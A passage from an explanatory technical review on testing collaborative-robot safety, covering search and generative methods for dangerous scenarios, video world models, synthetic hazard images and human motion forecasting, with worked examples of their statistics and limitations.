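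The researchers compared methods by the total severity of the scenarios in the archive, so a method scores well if it fills many cells with bad outcomes. After 10,000 simulations, the better of two surrogate methods scored about 113,000, the best search without a surrogate 87,000 and random sampling 62,000. The maximum possible score, with a 100-second scenario in every cell, is 175,500. With a different pair of features, the surrogate methods still beat random sampling but did not clearly beat the simplest quality-diversity search.

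When Bhatt and colleagues let the search vary the person's speed and rationality as well as the package positions, the surrogate lost its advantage (a score of 120,790 with it and 120,687 without). They suggest that the outcome is harder to predict in this case because small changes in the person affect it much more than small changes in the layout. The person's behaviour is usually the biggest unknown in a hazard analysis, so engineers may get the least help from a surrogate when they most need it.

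Bhatt and colleagues then recreated four of the scenarios with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated movements. In one, the software was slow to infer the person's goal, so the arm set off for the same package as the person and had to go all the way back to another. In a second, the software inferred the goal correctly, but the arm came close to its joint limits and had to start again. The recreations show that the real arm behaves this way if a person moves as the simulated one did, but not how often people move like that.

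All of these failures are delays because the search tried to lengthen the finishing time. A search for injuries would need a measure like the contact force that Huck and colleagues used. The search also exposed an error in the simulation, which treated some positions as out of reach although the real arm could get to them.

### Steering a generative model towards danger

In all of these searches, an engineer decides by hand what makes up a scenario. A generative model can automate part of this work. Nikolaidis and his collaborators trained a generative adversarial network on human-designed game levels, then ran quality-diversity search over the network's input codes instead of over individual level features. The resulting levels were varied but still resembled the originals. A second program repaired invalid levels with as few changes as possible. The same method could search the codes of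 a variational autoencoder trained on reaches from the loading cell. Each code would decode into a complete movement, so engineers would not have to list the possible actions. However, the search could find only movements that the decoder had learned to produce.

Diffusion models allow a more direct approach called guidance, in which a score for danger influences every denoising step. (This differs from the guidance in image generators, which makes samples more typical.) At step t, the network's noise estimate ε_θ gives a guess at the finished movement:

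x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

The software then shifts this guess in the direction that raises a risk score R:

x̃ = x̂ + α · Σ_t · ∇R(x̂)

Here α sets the guidance strength, Σ_t is the noise variance at that step, and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the noisy sample x_t. If R rises as the hand gets closer to the robot, each shift bends the hand's path slightly towards the arm. The next denoising step pulls the path back towards movements that resemble the training data.

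Ideally, this process samples from a distribution proportional to p(x) · e^(λR(x)), where p is the distribution the model learned and λ grows with the guidance strength. Suppose the reach under the arm has R = 1 and every other reach has R = 0. Setting λ = ln 999, or about 6.9, raises the share of samples showing the reach under the arm from 0.1% to 50%.

If the model gives the reach under the arm a probability of zero, guidance can't produce it, because multiplying zero by 999 still gives zero. If the model wrongly gives a 0.1% probability to a hand passing through the bench into the arm, guidance amplifies that mistake as much as it amplifies the real hazard. Stronger guidance therefore makes samples both more dangerous and less believable.

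*AnchorDrive* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off for highway driving. First, a language model steers two cars into a collision described by the user, such as one car cutting in and braking, while a second language-model component checks each step of the plan. Then a diffusion model redraws the traffic, using guidance that pulls it close to a few key points of the planned crash rather than towards a higher risk score. The guidance also penalises leaving the road and hitting other vehicles.

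They compared the method with LD-Scene, which uses a language model to write the guidance function for a diffusion model, and LLMscenario, which uses a language model to rewrite recorded trajectories directly.

| Method | Scenarios with the intended collision | Distance from real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| LD-Scene | 69% | 0.72 |
| AnchorDrive | 86% | 1.15 |
| AnchorDrive, first stage only | 91% | 2.43 |
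| LLMscenario | 83% | 7.64 |

The right-hand column measures how far the generated speeds and accelerations are from those in recorded traffic, so lower is better. Redrawing the traffic lowered AnchorDrive's collision rate by five percentage points and more than halved its distance from real driving. LLMscenario produced fewer collisions than AnchorDrive and less realistic traffic, so less danger doesn't always mean more realism. But among the other three rows, more collisions came with less realistic traffic.

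This measure of realism is fairly weak, because a car can have an ordinary speed and acceleration at every moment and still do something no driver would do. Similarly, a simulated hand could move at a normal speed to a place where no worker would put it. Probability is also a poor test, because foreseeable misuse can be very rare. It would be better to ask people who know the job whether they can imagine a worker making the simulated movement, and why.

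### From roads to robot cells

Most research on guided generation concerns driving. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 studies on generative models in that field. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) generates images and video of harm to people near a robot arm, but it uses them to teach robot models to reject unsafe instructions, not to test a protective stop.

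The same mathematics of guidance applies when x is a list of joint positions instead of car positions. The method of fixing a few key moments and generating the rest also carries over. For example, an engineer could specify that the person's hand is under the robot's arm at 0.8 seconds and use a diffusion model to generate the movement that leads there.

The data carry over less well. Jiang and colleagues trained their model on recordings of about 110,000 vehicles, and described each vehicle at each moment by its position, heading and speed. Describing a human body's pose takes dozens of joint angles. Robot cells also vary more than highways, where lanes limit where a car can go. Each cell has its own layout and tasks, so a model trained on one may be of little use in another.

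Collisions also have to be scored differently than on a highway, where any collision is a failure. An arm that relies on power and force limiting may touch people, so the risk score has to account for force and body region. This makes guidance harder, because guidance needs a gradient. The risk metric from the 2021 search stays at zero whenever the robot moves slower than the threshold, which leaves a sampler with no gradient to follow, and it jumps at the moment of contact. Nikolaidis notes that gradients are typically unavailable for interactions with people and suggests approximating them, for example with a surrogate network.

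The last difference is that AnchorDrive generates the paths of both cars in the collision, so no driving system gets a chance to brake. Testing a robot cell this way could produce collisions that its protective stop would have prevented. Testing the stop requires the robot's actual controller to respond inside the simulation, so the generator should control only the worker. The worker's movement may then need to change in response to the robot, which a path generated in advance doesn't allow.

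### Language models that propose and revise

A language model can propose events that no camera has recorded. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses this ability in a scenario-generation loop that runs on a laptop. One language model drafts scenarios in a structured text format from descriptions of the environment, the robot, its safety requirements and the task. A different model criticises each draft, because Hodge and colleagues had noticed that a single model tended to approve its own work. The first model then revises the draft, ordinary software checks the format, and a simulator runs the result.

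After 50 simulated runs, the model writes similar scenarios if the robot succeeded in 45 or fewer, hit obstacles more than 24 times, or visited less than 75% of its targets on average. Otherwise, the model receives short descriptions of recent scenarios and has to propose something different.

Hodge and colleagues used a simulated vehicle in their test, with no robot arm and no people. The vehicle had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting fixed obstacles. They generated 512 scenarios with the loop and 512 with each of two random methods, and ran every scenario 50 times. The vehicle succeeded in about 80% of runs on the random layouts. On the loop's layouts, it succeeded less often and had more collisions.

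It isn't clear how much of this came from clever scenario design. The loop usually used the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, while the random methods varied both numbers. More obstacles are likely to cause more collisions wherever they are placed, so a fairer baseline would have placed 10 obstacles and 20 tiles at random every time.

The criticism step can also make a scenario milder. One of the worst layouts packed obstacles around the robot's starting point and caused 144 collisions in 50 runs. The revised version thinned them out to leave a clear corridor, and collisions fell to 89, although the robot ran out of time in 15 runs instead of 2. Criticism aimed at making scenarios plausible may remove the feature that made one dangerous, so engineers should keep the drafts as well as the revisions.

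For the loading cell, such a loop might propose a scenario where a part rolls under the arm while the tray is full. The simulator would then need a worker who can crouch, a part that can roll and a controller that responds to both. Hodge and colleagues leave moving obstacles to future work, so nobody has shown that this loop works for scenarios that depend on a person's movement.

### How often a failure would happen

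None of these methods measures how often a failure would occur in a real robot cell. Huck and colleagues found 34 hazardous behaviours in 500 runs, but their search deliberately looked for hazards, so the 7% rate does not estimate how many real cycles would be dangerous. An archive reflects real frequencies even less, because it gives common and rare combinations one entry each.

Importance sampling can recover a frequency if the engineer knows how much more often the simulation produces each kind of event than real work does. Suppose an engineer simulates the loading cell, raises the reach under the arm from 0.1% of cycles to 50%, runs 1,000 cycles and sees 40 collisions, all of them during such reaches. Each of those reaches was 500 times too common, so each collision counts with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002:

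40 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.00008

That is 8 collisions in 100,000 cycles. A simple calculation gives the same answer. About 500 of the runs contained the reach, 40 of those (8%) ended in a collision, and 8% of 0.1% is 0.008%. At 120 cycles an hour, the cell would have a collision about every 104 hours.

The saving is large. The standard error of this estimate is about 1.2 collisions per 100,000 cycles. Simulating ordinary work with the same precision would take about 520,000 cycles, and 1,000 ordinary cycles would have a 92% chance of showing no collision at all. (How much testing without any failure would satisfy a certifier is a separate question.)

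Making one hazard more common leaves fewer runs for everything else. Ordinary reaches now make up half of the simulation instead of 99.9%, so each one has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. A single collision at the tray in the 1,000 runs would have raised the estimate from 8 to about 208 per 100,000. A method that concentrates on the expected hazard can therefore give an estimate that looks precise but would change greatly with one unexpected event.

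The weights also have to be known, as they are in this example because the engineer chose the 50% directly. A guided diffusion model changes the probability of every movement by an amount that is hard to calculate, so its collisions can't be weighted reliably. One solution is to choose the type of reach at random with known probabilities, then let an unguided model generate the movement within that type. The accuracy of the 8% collision rate still depends on whether simulated workers crouch and reach as real ones do.

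The accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on the assumed 0.1%. If workers reach under the arm in 0.2% of cycles, the same 40 collisions imply a rate of 16 per 100,000 cycles, and at 0.05% they imply 4. An engineer who filmed 500 cycles and saw one such reach could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate of reaching is between about 0.005% and 1.1%. The collision estimate would then range from 0.4 to 89 per 100,000 cycles, and more simulation would not narrow that range.

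Watching real work for 20 eight-hour shifts would narrow the collision estimate. In that time, the worker completes 19,200 cycles and reaches under the arm about 19 times. Counting those reaches would put the reach rate between roughly 0.06% and 0.15% of cycles, and the collision estimate between 5 and 12 per 100,000 cycles.

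## Generated people, scenes and video as safety tests

The searches described so far ran in simulations that engineers built by hand. Generative models can do much of this work. A language model can write the scenario, a motion model can animate the person, and a video model can replace the simulator. This makes tests easier to build and more varied, but it can also introduce new errors. A generated worker may move in ways no real worker would, or a part may appear on the bench without anyone putting it there.

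### From a script to a simulated person

In *HRIBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used generative models to build tests for 13 collaborative tasks. A language model turns a description of the task and its objects into a script. Each step specifies the person's role, the goal, any constraints on timing or order, the range of movements the person might make, and what counts as success. The model also specifies the scene and parts of the scoring.

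Liu and colleagues then used HY-Motion-1.0, a flow-matching text-to-motion model, to turn each written description of a movement into a moving skeleton. A sentence such as "the worker points at the bin" doesn't determine where the hand ends up, so a further step adjusts the hands, torso and direction of approach to fit the script. The software also varies the person's timing and the objects' positions, producing more than 50 versions of each task.

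Finally, the software runs everything in a simulator and rejects trajectories with unreachable positions, bodies passing deep into objects, unusable camera views, steps in the wrong order, no test for success, or a hand that misses its target region. Inspectors then remove episodes that don't run properly or don't make sense. Of 2,000 generated trajectories, 786 (39%) passed both stages.

A generated scene in which a hand passes through a table is useless as a safety test. But a worker who does things in the wrong order or puts a hand in the wrong place may be making a realistic mistake, and Huck and colleagues deliberately searched for such mistakes. In HRIBench, a test can contain a mistake only if the script includes it.

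Filtering also changes how often each kind of movement appears. Suppose an engineer generates 1,000 reaches to the tray and 1,000 reaches under the arm for the loading cell. Crouching beneath an arm is harder to animate, so perhaps 60% of the tray reaches pass the filters but only 10% of the reaches under the arm. The latter then make up a seventh of the tests instead of half. The engineer can correct this by generating more reaches under the arm, but will notice the problem only by counting rejections separately for each kind of movement.

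### What happens when the person intrudes

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three robot policies on 50 trajectories per task and tested each on 10 others. GR00T N1.5 and π0.5 are vision-language-action (VLA) policies, learned controllers that turn camera images and an instruction into robot motion. ACT is a simpler policy that imitates demonstrations. In the tasks, an instructor shows the robot what to do, a collaborator works with it (in a handover, for example), and an intruder disrupts its work.

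| Person's role | GR00T N1.5 success | π0.5 success | ACT success | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.433 | 0.984–0.993 |
| Collaborator | 0.500 | 0.457 | 0.371 | 0.987–1.000 |
| Intruder | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.721–0.735 |

The success rate of 0.100 counts only episodes in which the robot recovered and finished the task, so a robot that stopped safely but never restarted would presumably fail. The rate therefore doesn't mean that the robot hit the intruder in 90% of episodes. The safety score combines collisions and contact with measures such as whether the robot recognised contradictory instructions, so it isn't a collision rate either. Liu and colleagues' more useful finding is that, in the failures, the policies frequently carried on with the original plan after the person had interfered, which led to unsafe proximity.

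The test sample is also small, at 10 trajectories per task. The success rates are consistent with 3 successes in 30 intruder episodes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 27%.

The researchers fixed the intruder's timing in advance so that every policy faced the same disruption. This makes the comparison fair, but the simulated person doesn't react to the robot. The simulator also approximates contact from the positions of hands and objects rather than calculating realistic forces, so it can't be used to check whether a touch would stay within the limits for power and force limiting. Liu and colleagues warn against treating HRIBench as a real-world safety evaluation.

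*Generative AI-Driven High-Fidelity Human Motion Simulation* (2025) checks whether generated industrial movements are realistic by comparing them, joint by joint, with recordings of people. Speed is especially important to check because if the generated workers never approach faster than 1.0 m/s, instead of the standard 1.6 m/s, the robot in the loading cell could pass thousands of tests with a separation distance 0.24 m too short.

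So far, the evidence for using generated people is stronger for training robots than for testing their safety. Liu and colleagues trained GR00T N1.5 for a small real arm on 20 human-guided demonstrations for each of three tasks, and it succeeded in 3 of 30 trials. When they first trained it on generated simulations of the same tasks, it succeeded in 13 of 30, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.007).

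### Video in place of a simulator

HRIBench still needs a conventional simulator with a 3D model of every object. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robotic Video World Models* that such simulators rely on simplified physics and handle soft objects like cloth badly. A world model can learn from footage instead. Given the current camera image and the robot's next movements, it generates the images that should follow. The robot's policy then uses those images to choose the next movements, and the loop continues without a real robot.

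Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tested this approach on a two-armed tabletop robot. The team fine-tuned Veo 2, a diffusion model that generates video from text, on robot recordings so that it follows a given sequence of robot poses. The model generates the views from the robot's four cameras (one overhead, one at the side and one on each wrist) together as one tiled picture. Each test lasts eight seconds, after which a person watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded. The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials with eight versions of the policy and five tasks.

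They used two measures of agreement. One is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates. The other, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), penalises putting policies in the wrong order:

MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| · w_ij

Here R_i is the real success rate of policy i, and w_ij is 1 if the video model ranks policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Each policy therefore contributes the largest gap in real success rate among its wrongly ordered pairs, and a perfect ranking scores 0.

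Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 70% and 40% of real trials, and the video model predicts 35%, 40% and 20%. The model ranks the first two in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 10 percentage points, so the MMRV is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. The correlation is 0.88. Both values look good, although each prediction is only about half the true rate.

The real results show a similar pattern. The model ranked the policies accurately, and its predictions correlated strongly with reality, but the predicted success rates were too low. The team points to the model's limitations, starting with poor simulation of contact. This may not matter to a developer choosing between two policies, but a safety case needs absolute rates. Underestimating success can also hide hazards. For example, if the robot in the video drops a hot bolt at the start, the video never shows it carrying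 the bolt towards someone's hand.

### Editing the first frame

The world model needs only a starting image, so engineers can create a new test by editing a photograph. The Gemini Robotics team described a change in words, and an image model applied it to the overhead camera's view. A second fine-tuned version of Veo then generated matching views for the other three cameras. For the loading cell, an engineer could add a fallen part or a second worker's hand to a photograph of the bench without modelling either in 3D.

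The team tried four kinds of change: a coloured cloth as background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. They then built the same scenes with real objects. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the video model correctly predicted that the soft toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. The MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation 0.86, though four kinds of change are too few to estimate a correlation reliably. The videos also helped explain the failures. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana.

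### Red teaming without a person at risk

Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave. The team calls its version predictive red teaming, a term from a 2025 paper by Majumdar and others. That earlier work also edited images but predicted failures from how unusual the first image was. A video world model lets the policy act through a whole episode, so the test can reveal danger that develops only once the robot moves.

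The team generated pairs of a request and an image, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to filter them. They kept a pair only if the scene contained a hazard and the danger was clear only from the request and image together. The pair also had to include either an ambiguity, such as which object the request meant, where to put it or how to hold it, or a person whom a wrong movement could injure. The team left out requests that are dangerous in themselves, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a separate filter can refuse those without running the policy.

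In one scenario, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The robot moved its gripper towards the block and touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

The replication is good evidence that a video model can find real hazards before anyone is in danger. But the Gemini Robotics team doesn't report how often a predicted hazard failed to occur in reality, or how often a dangerous scene looked safe on video. Missed hazards matter more for safety, and rebuilding only the scenes that looked dangerous on video can't reveal them.

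If an engineer generates 200 scenes for the loading cell and 20 look dangerous, rebuilding those 20 would show how many were false alarms. To check for missed hazards, the engineer would also have to rebuild a random sample of the other 180. If the sample had 60 scenes and all were safe, up to seven of the other 120 could still be dangerous, at 95% confidence.

*RedVLA* (2026) gives some idea of how repeatable such behaviour can be. Its experiments placed a knife on the object that a real arm was meant to pick up, or cups in the arm's path. The policies succeeded in over 90% of ordinary trials, but with the hazards added, the arm grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with 10 trials per task. These scenes were designed to cause trouble, so the figure does not measure how many other dangerous scenes the method would miss.

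In the Veo test, the world model receives the robot's future poses but no instructions for the person, so whether the hand stays still or pulls away depends on what the model generates. The video shows the gripper touching the hand, but not how hard. An engineer could work out the gripper's speed from its commanded poses, but would still need a force measurement to compare the contact with the permitted limits.

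### Where generated video goes wrong

The Gemini Robotics team published an example in which a new object appears while the gripper is handling a different one. *MEND* (2026) would count this as a hallucination, which it defines as a predicted state that the real system could not have reached with the actions taken. An object appearing from nowhere is impossible whatever the robot does, but the definition also covers states that are possible in general and wrong for the action taken, such as a gripper closing when the command was to stay open. That kind of error is harder to spot because every frame looks normal.

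Some models largely ignore the robot's actions and generate whatever usually happens next. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes a simple way to test for this by shuffling the actions between examples and checking whether the prediction error changes. If the error hardly changes, the model wasn't using the actions. The paper also reports that generated scenes drift from reality most often in states with little training data. The reach under the arm is such a state, so a video model is likely to be least reliable in the most important test.

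Contact is another weak point. In *RoboWorld* (2026), generated scenes were typically stable until the robot touched something, after which the object might disintegrate or change shape. Errors also build up because the model generates each new stretch of video from its own earlier output. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed several models for 40 seconds and saw camera views drift and objects lose their identity. Giving a model a memory of earlier frames improved the video throughout that period. The eight seconds in the Veo study would cover only about a quarter of a 30-second loading cycle.

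Scoring the videos automatically introduces further errors. The Gemini Robotics team used human judges and hopes to replace them with vision-language models, which interpret images and text together. In *RoboWorld*, such a model sometimes classified a task as successful when the scene had barely changed. In the *GigaWorld-1* experiments, an automatic score for the physics of contact correlated slightly negatively (−0.11) with people's overall ratings of whether a video matched the real outcome. A scoring model trained on human ratings did much better, matching people's ratings exactly on 87.8% of videos.

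Some video models take a written instruction instead of robot actions. In *RoboTrustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven of these models instructions that conflicted with the starting image, such as a request to pick up something that wasn't there. The models sometimes created the missing object to complete the task. Such videos may help illustrate a scenario, but they don't test a robot policy, because no policy chose the movements.

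### Failures that turn into successes

Several 2026 studies found that world models predicted too much success, the opposite of the bias in the Veo study. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), the robot should have failed to lift a milk carton, but the generated video showed a clean lift. A likely reason is that the training videos mostly showed successful attempts. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two world models overestimated success most for the weakest policies, which made bad policies look more like good ones. Since the bias can go either way, engineers can't apply the same correction to every model.

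In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined how policies fail as well as how often they succeed. They ran the same policies in seven world models and in a conventional simulator, which served as the reference. The best world model's success rates correlated at 0.597 with the simulator's. For the stage at which policies failed, such as grasping or placing, no model's correlation exceeded 0.095. When they reran the simulator, the two correlations were 0.942 and 0.903, so random variation explains little of the difference between the world models and the simulator.

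They also tested small changes to a scene that sharply reduced a policy's success rate. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to 0%. Of seven world models, four predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such changes, 95.2% of the seven models' predictions understated the size of the effect. Because the researchers had selected changes with large effects, even an unbiased but inaccurate model would often understate them. Still, an engineer who relied on these models could easily conclude that a robot tolerates changes that make it fail.

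More varied training data can reduce the bias. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, took successful robot demonstrations and altered the actions, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early. They ran the altered actions in simulation or on a real arm to see which failed, then retrained the world model on the results. In 30 failed attempts to move a cup with a real arm, a model retrained only on successes predicted a success-like outcome 27 times. Two models also retrained on the altered actions did so 10 and 12 times.

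The improvement came with more errors on successful attempts. On one set of simulated tasks, the share of failures that the model rated as successes fell from 80% to 30%, but the share of successes that it rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On another set, the model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99.4% of successes as failures. A model that rates nearly every attempt as a failure will rarely miss a real one, so a test of whether its ratings are too optimistic has to include successful attempts as well.

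*DreamTrue* (2026) also trained a world model on altered actions. Its predicted success rates were off by an average of 7.08 percentage points, compared with 12.92 for a conventional simulator, and had almost no overall bias. That may be accurate enough to choose between policies, but the error is far too large for estimating hazards that occur once in a thousand cycles.

Another option is to identify unreliable generated video and leave it out. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a second model to give each eight-frame segment a hallucination score, using comparisons between generated and recorded video of the same actions. In safety testing, however, if generated video is worst at the moment of contact, discarding every suspicious clip could remove the collisions and leave only reassuring tests. It would be better to rebuild those scenes with props or run them in a conventional simulator.

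### Pictures made from accident reports

Generative models can also produce still images of hazards, either to teach workers or to train cameras to recognise danger. Photographs of accidents are scarce, but the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has tens of thousands of written reports of severe injuries. Neece, Smetana and Khazanovich (2026), in *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images*, selected 75 reports from road and bridge construction. A language model described the site, the work and the hazard in each report, and an image model turned the description into a picture. In a second version, the image model produced a sequence of four pictures, from the empty site to the accident.

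Three construction professionals and three students rated the results. Single pictures scored 4.14 out of 5 for realism and 4.07 for matching the report. The reviewers considered 81.1% of the single pictures acceptable for teaching, compared with 61.0% of the sequences, where an early mistake carried over into later pictures. Two reviewers supplied about 84% of the ratings, so these figures largely reflect their judgement.

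Only 62.3% of the ratings for single pictures were positive on the stricter question of whether the picture showed the hazard in the report. So a picture can look real but show the wrong accident. A teacher can discard such a picture, but a detector trained on it would learn from a false label. If the same rate applied to 1,000 generated pictures meant to show a worker reaching under a robot arm, nearly 380 would show something else.

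Acharjee, Ratul and colleagues (2025), in *Scene Graph-Guided Generative AI Framework for Synthesizing and Evaluating Industrial Hazard Scenarios*, tried to check the content automatically. Their software turns an accident report into a scene graph (a list of objects and the relations between them) and generates a picture from it. A vision-language model then checks each statement in the graph against the picture. For trip hazards caused by plastic packaging, the only type they tested, four image models scored between 0.35 and 0.52 out of 1. A standard measure of how well an image matches its caption barely distinguished the four models, scoring them all between 0.29 and 0.31. The language model occasionally made a scene safer than the report described, for instance by adding a warning sign beside a wet floor.

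Neither group trained a hazard detector on its pictures, but Neece and colleagues cite two earlier studies that trained detectors on synthetic images. Kim and Yi (2024) used 3,585 generated images of 27 kinds of construction hazard, and their detector reached a mean average precision of about 64%. Xiong and Tang (2021) added dust from a game engine to construction images, trained a detector only on those images, and tested it on 1,015 real photographs. The detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, was 0.93 out of 1.

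The dust result shows that a detector trained on synthetic images can work on real ones, but dust is much easier to generate than a hand about to be crushed. Neither figure shows that synthetic images improve detection, which would require training the same detector with and without them and testing both versions on real photographs. An engineer could do this fairly easily for the loading cell by testing on photographs from the staged part-dropping trials with a locked arm.

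## Forecasting human motion

Generated scenarios help engineers before a robot cell goes into service. Once the cell is running, a motion forecaster can estimate where the worker's body will be over the next second or so. It takes the worker's poses, typically from the last 0.3 to 2.5 seconds, and returns one or more possible continuations. The separation formula already contains a crude forecast, because it assumes the worker might head for the arm at 1.6 m/s at any moment. A learned forecaster is useful if it can rule out some of the movements the formula allows for without ruling out any that actually happen.

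### Skeletons and cosine waves

Cameras or body markers first record the person as a skeleton, a list of joints with three coordinates each. With J joints, a pose is 3J numbers, and a movement is a table with one row per video frame. Many researchers test on Human3.6M, which contains recordings of 11 actors doing everyday things such as walking, smoking and taking photos. The model usually receives 25 frames (0.5 s) of a 17-joint skeleton and predicts the next 100 (2 s).

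A skeleton represents joints as points, so software has to wrap each limb in a solid shape before checking for contact with a robot. Thumm and colleagues use capsules sized from a standard table of body measurements. Some skeletons also stop at the wrist and leave out the fingers, which reach nearly 0.2 m further.

Many forecasters don't work on joint positions directly. They first apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the path of each coordinate as a sum of cosine waves:

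y_k = c_k · Σ_n x_n · cos(π(n + ½)k / N)

Here x_n is the coordinate in frame n, N is the number of frames, and c_k is a scaling constant. y_0 represents the average position, the next few coefficients represent slow movements, and the last ones are mostly sensor noise. The software keeps only the first L coefficients, which shrinks the data, and the inverse transform then gives a smooth path.

TransFusion, the diffusion forecaster by Tian and colleagues, represents each coordinate of a 2.5 s, 125-frame motion sequence with the first 20 coefficients of a discrete cosine transform. Keeping 30 coefficients didn't make the forecasts more accurate on average. But the fastest of the 20 cosine waves takes about 0.13 s to go from peak to trough, so the model smooths out sharper movements, such as a flinch or an abrupt stop.

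### TransFusion step by step

To train TransFusion, the software repeats these steps:

1. Take a recorded movement of 2.5 s and apply the DCT.
2. Take the first 0.5 s of the same movement, repeat its last pose until the sequence is 2.5 s long, and apply the DCT to that as well. This tells the model what the person has been doing.
3. Add noise to the coefficients from step 1, at one of 1,000 levels, and train a transformer to estimate that noise, as in any diffusion model. The transformer also receives the noise level and the coefficients from step 2.

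About one training example in five omits the past movement, so the model also learns what human movement looks like in general.

To make a forecast, the software starts from random coefficients and removes noise in 100 steps. After each step, it converts the coefficients back into positions and overwrites the first 0.5 s with the movement the cameras recorded, plus noise at the level for that step, so that the generated future stays consistent with the observed movement. Each new set of random coefficients gives a different future, and Tian and colleagues draw 50 of them per observation. In the loading cell, the 50 predicted hands should spread out towards the tray and the second bin at the start of a reach, then converge on one of these targets as the worker's hand approaches it.

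### How far off the forecasts are

For a single forecast, the usual measure is the mean per-joint position error (MPJPE), which is the distance between the predicted and actual position, averaged over all joints:

MPJPE = (1/J) Σ_j ‖p̂_j − p_j‖

A forecasting model should at least be more accurate than a baseline that repeats the person's last observed pose. Thumm and colleagues report results on the Human3.6M dataset for this baseline, several published models and their own model. SiMLPe, a small neural network, has the lowest error among them.

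| Error in mm after | 80 ms | 160 ms | 320 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the last pose | 23.8 | 44.4 | 76.1 | 88.2 |
| SiMLPe | 9.6 | 21.7 | 46.3 | 57.3 |
| Thumm and colleagues' model | 22.0 | 30.7 | 56.1 | 69.4 |

SiMLPe cuts the error by 60% at 80 ms but only by 35% at 400 ms. Thumm and colleagues' model, which estimates its own uncertainty, barely beats a frozen pose at 80 ms. They think this is because their model covers 13 joints while the published results cover 22. If so, the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

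The robot in the loading cell takes 0.4 s to react and stop, and the separation formula allows for the worker moving 0.64 m in that time. The average joint in Human3.6M moves only 0.088 m in 0.4 s, so most of the gap between the worst case and typical movement comes from people usually moving slowly. A forecast that the person will stay still needs no neural network and has an average error of 0.088 m. SiMLPe reduces that error by 0.03 m. Neither average measures how far a hand travels in the fastest reaches, which are the reason for the 0.64 m allowance.

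Models that draw many futures need other measures. The most common is the average displacement error (ADE) of the best sample:

ADE = min_s (1/F) Σ_t ‖x̂_t^s − x_t‖

where s runs over the samples and t over the F future frames. The final displacement error (FDE) does the same for the last frame alone. Both treat a whole pose as one long vector, so they come out larger than an error per joint. TransFusion's ADE of 0.358 m on Human3.6M would be about 0.09 m per joint if every joint were equally far off. Diversity is the average distance between pairs of samples, whether or not any of them is right.

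The best-of-many error can favour a forecaster that would let the robot hit someone. Suppose the worker really is reaching under the arm, and two forecasters each draw 50 futures:

- Forecaster A puts 49 hands at the tray and one under the arm, 0.02 m from where the real hand ends up.
- Forecaster B puts 20 hands at the tray and 30 under the arm, all of them between 0.08 m and 0.15 m from the real position.

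Forecaster A ranks higher than forecaster B because its error is 0.02 m and B's is 0.08 m. But if the robot stops whenever at least 5% of the sampled futures enter the space under the arm, it will stop with B, which puts 60% of its futures there, and keep moving with A, which puts 2% there. The engineer could make the robot stop for a single future instead, but then a forecaster that wrongly sent 5% of its samples under the arm would stop the robot in 92% of ordinary cycles (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ for 50 samples).

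Published forecasters differ in a similar way. Tian and colleagues argue that the closest sample alone is a poor guide for human-robot collaboration, so they also computed the errors of the median and worst of the 50 samples.

| Forecaster | Diversity | Best of 50 | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivSamp | 15.3 | 0.370 | 0.924 | 2.497 |
| BeLFusion | 7.6 | 0.372 | 0.673 | 1.355 |
| HumanMAC | 6.3 | 0.369 | 0.585 | 1.085 |
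| TransFusion | 6.0 | 0.358 | 0.575 | 1.063 |

*(ADE and diversity in metres, Human3.6M)*

DivSamp's best sample is as accurate as HumanMAC's, but DivSamp's median error is 58% higher and its worst error is more than twice as high. DivSamp also has the highest diversity score, partly because it predicts movements that are far from what the person did.

The median has the opposite fault. A forecaster that sent all 50 hands to the tray would have an excellent median error in 90% of loading cycles and would never predict the second bin. For safety, it would be more direct to count how often a person entered the arm's path after the forecaster had given that almost no chance. (Calibrated bounds build on this kind of count.)

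Tian and colleagues also tested TransFusion on a person and a robot arm collecting screws from a table, with 400 recorded movements for training and 63 for testing. The best of 50 samples had an ADE of 0.035 m over 1.2 s. This is encouraging, but the skeleton had just five joints and ended at the wrist, and the figure doesn't measure how many of the other 49 samples would have been useful to the robot.

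### One step instead of a hundred

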